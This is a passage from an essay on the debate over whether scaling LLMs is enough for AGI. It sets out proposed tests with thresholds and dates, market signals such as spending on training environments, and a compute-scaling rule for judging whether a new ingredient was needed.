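One commenter complained that Ruthenis would change his mind only once LLMs were already AGI. Another replied that this may be unavoidable, because people have often thought a task required general intelligence until a narrow program did it, as with chess. Others suggested intermediate tests, such as playing new games against average people, completing jobs on freelance sites and graduating from a remote university. ARC Prize's games have since covered a version of the first test, and the *Remote Labor Index* has covered a version of the second.

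In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. He would change his mind if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and at a similar rate, but there is no agreed way to measure this. He once proposed training an LLM on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, to see whether it could learn to use the idea from examples. When someone predicted that a near-future model would succeed, Tsvi said he would not be very surprised and that the example had been confused. One difficulty with the experiment is deciding which related mathematics to remove as well.

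Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. A success would be hard to reconcile with Tom Zahavy's claim that LLMs cannot make the jump to new axioms. A failure would mean little, because the model would have far less text to learn from than today's models, and because nearly all people would fail the same test despite having general capability.

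Tests set in invented worlds avoid the shortage of old text. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides theory-building into separate skills, such as predicting what happens in new situations and finding errors in one's own theory, and tests each in a made-up physical world. Researchers can test current models this way without retraining them.

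### Tests still to be run

The thresholds and dates below are proposals that neither side has agreed to. In every test except the comparison of architectures, the agent's weights stay fixed and people give it no help beyond what a human participant would get.

| Test and set-up | Sufficiency view predicts | Missing-ingredient view predicts | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One job for a year.** An agent, a copy with its memory erased and 20 new employees handle similar cases | The agent keeps improving alongside the employees | Its gains level off within weeks | From month 2 to month 12, experience improves the agent at least 80% as much as the median employee | December 2028 |
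| **Skill per hour of practice.** Agents and people learn a newly invented game as complex as chess. Agents play only as many practice games as people manage in 20 hours | Agents learn about as fast as people | Agents need many times more practice | Agents win at least 45% of games against people with equal practice | December 2027 |
| **A field with no training environments.** A developer leaves one field out of a model's reinforcement learning, then trains a second copy on it | Skills from other fields carry over | Most of the skill requires direct training | The untrained copy performs at least 80% as well as the trained one | December 2027 |
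| **No automatic check.** Editors compare 200 pairs of long articles, one by an agent and one by a professional, without knowing which is which | Editors like both about equally | Editors clearly prefer the professionals | Editors choose the agent's article at least 45% of the time | December 2028 |
| **A rival architecture.** An LLM agent and a rival get equal compute, data and tuning at three scales, then do unfamiliar tasks | Any lead the rival has shrinks with scale | The rival's lead grows | The rival leads by at least 10 points at the largest scale, and its lead is growing | December 2029 |

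The game test measures practice by the number of games played, not by time, because a computer can play thousands of games in an hour. Someone who defines AGI by economic output could object that needing many games doesn't matter if practice costs little, so the two sides should settle whether it matters before the test. The editors should also guess whether a person or an AI wrote each article. If they can usually tell, their preferences may reflect a dislike of AI prose as well as the quality of the articles.

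A developer could run the test of an untrained field now, with existing technology, if it were willing to leave that field out of the training for one version of a model. The test would give the clearest early evidence on whether each new field needs its own training.

Only the architecture test can show that a particular ingredient helps. If LLM agents fail the other tests, they may lack LeCun's world models, Sutton's continual learning or something nobody has thought of, or they may just need more scale. The architectures need to be compared at several scales, because the one that does better at a small scale may do worse at a larger one. Suppose an LLM agent scores 40, 48 and 56 as compute rises tenfold each time, while the rival scores 30, 45 and 60. The LLM agent leads at the first two scales but falls behind at the third. Both systems also need equal tuning, because engineers have already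 spent years improving transformers.

### What developers' purchases can show

Outsiders can watch whether developers keep buying training environments for particular fields. This spending should eventually fall if general practice is enough or if models learn on the job, but it should continue if each field needs its own training.

But developers might have good reason to keep buying training environments even if their models learned as well as people. Suppose learning a new accounting program on the job costs $5 in computing for each customer. For a million customers, that is $5 million, so a $1 million environment that teaches the skill once would be cheaper. Continued spending on environments for common tools such as browsers is therefore weak evidence that models learn less well than people. Purchases of environments for one laboratory's slides or one company's procedures would be stronger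 evidence.

A fall in spending could have other explanations. Developers may have started to generate environments with their own models, as *Agent-World* did. Or they may have stopped buying them because the training no longer helped, which would count against the sufficiency view. The price and number of environments don't show which explanation is right. A better test would measure how much a model gains from training in a new field and whether that gain shrinks with each model generation.

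Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests other market signs to look for once models learn from their work. Customers would be reluctant to switch AI companies, because they would lose an AI with months of experience. Companies might offer discounts to customers who let models train on their sessions. Companies would also release their best models sooner, because they would lose a month of learning from customers for every month they used a model only internally. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it.

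These signs could mislead too. A customer might stay because a company's wrapper holds years of notes, even though the model's weights have never changed. A company might also delay a release for safety reasons, however well its model learns.

### If a small change is enough

Suppose that in 2028 a developer adds a short routine to an LLM agent. Every night, the routine adjusts a few of the agent's weights using the day's work and protects the weights that older skills depend on. The agent then becomes competent at nearly any office job. Defenders of scaling would call the routine ordinary engineering, while doubters would call it the missing ingredient. Ruthenis has already allowed for this outcome by saying that the different approach he expects may be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture".

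The length of the new code can't settle the argument, because a few lines can change what a system can learn. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* suggests placing AI methods on a family tree and asking how recent the common ancestor of AGI and LLMs will be. An agent with the nightly routine would be a very close relative of LLMs, whereas Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. The tree shows how much a new system differs from LLMs, but it can't show whether the system needed those differences to reach general capability.

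Timing can't settle the question either. The same essay gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, based on a rule of thumb that the time since the last big advance predicts the wait for the next. Many defenders of scaling expect AGI in about three years too. The essay also argues that if LLMs stopped improving, companies would quickly try the alternatives they already had, and progress would resume from the same point. A chart of the best scores might then show only a brief pause, or none, even though a new ingredient had been essential.

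A better rule is to check whether a modified system that passes the test could have passed through scale alone, without the modification. Before any test, both sides would register a complete recipe for a current system, covering its architecture, training objective, wrapper and learning during use. If a modified system later passed, researchers would train the registered version with up to 16 times as much compute, equivalent to two years of fourfold annual growth.

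| Score with the same compute | With 4 times as much | With 16 times as much | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 81 | 91 | Sufficiency: the change only saved time |
| 70 | 73 | 74 | Missing ingredient: the system needed the change |
| 70 | 76 | 82 | Undecided: the score is still rising |

The rule also covers many small improvements taken together. One commenter on *A Bear Case* describes a public effort to speed up the training of a small LLM, in which 21 innovations made it 15 times faster, an average of about 14% each. Removing all 21 would make training 15 times slower, which is within the 16-fold allowance, so together they would count as engineering.

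Training a leading model with 16 times the compute might cost more than anyone would pay. Researchers could instead train a series of smaller models with and without the change and see whether the gap closes as the models get larger. This would be less reliable, because some abilities may appear only in large models.

In the test of the nightly routine, the registered version would keep its weights fixed and rely on notes and retrieval. If extra compute let this version learn the same jobs, Greg Brockman would be right that where the memory is stored is a detail. If its score levelled off despite the extra compute, Hassabis would be right to count continual learning among the missing innovations, even if the routine that supplied it was only a few hundred lines of code.
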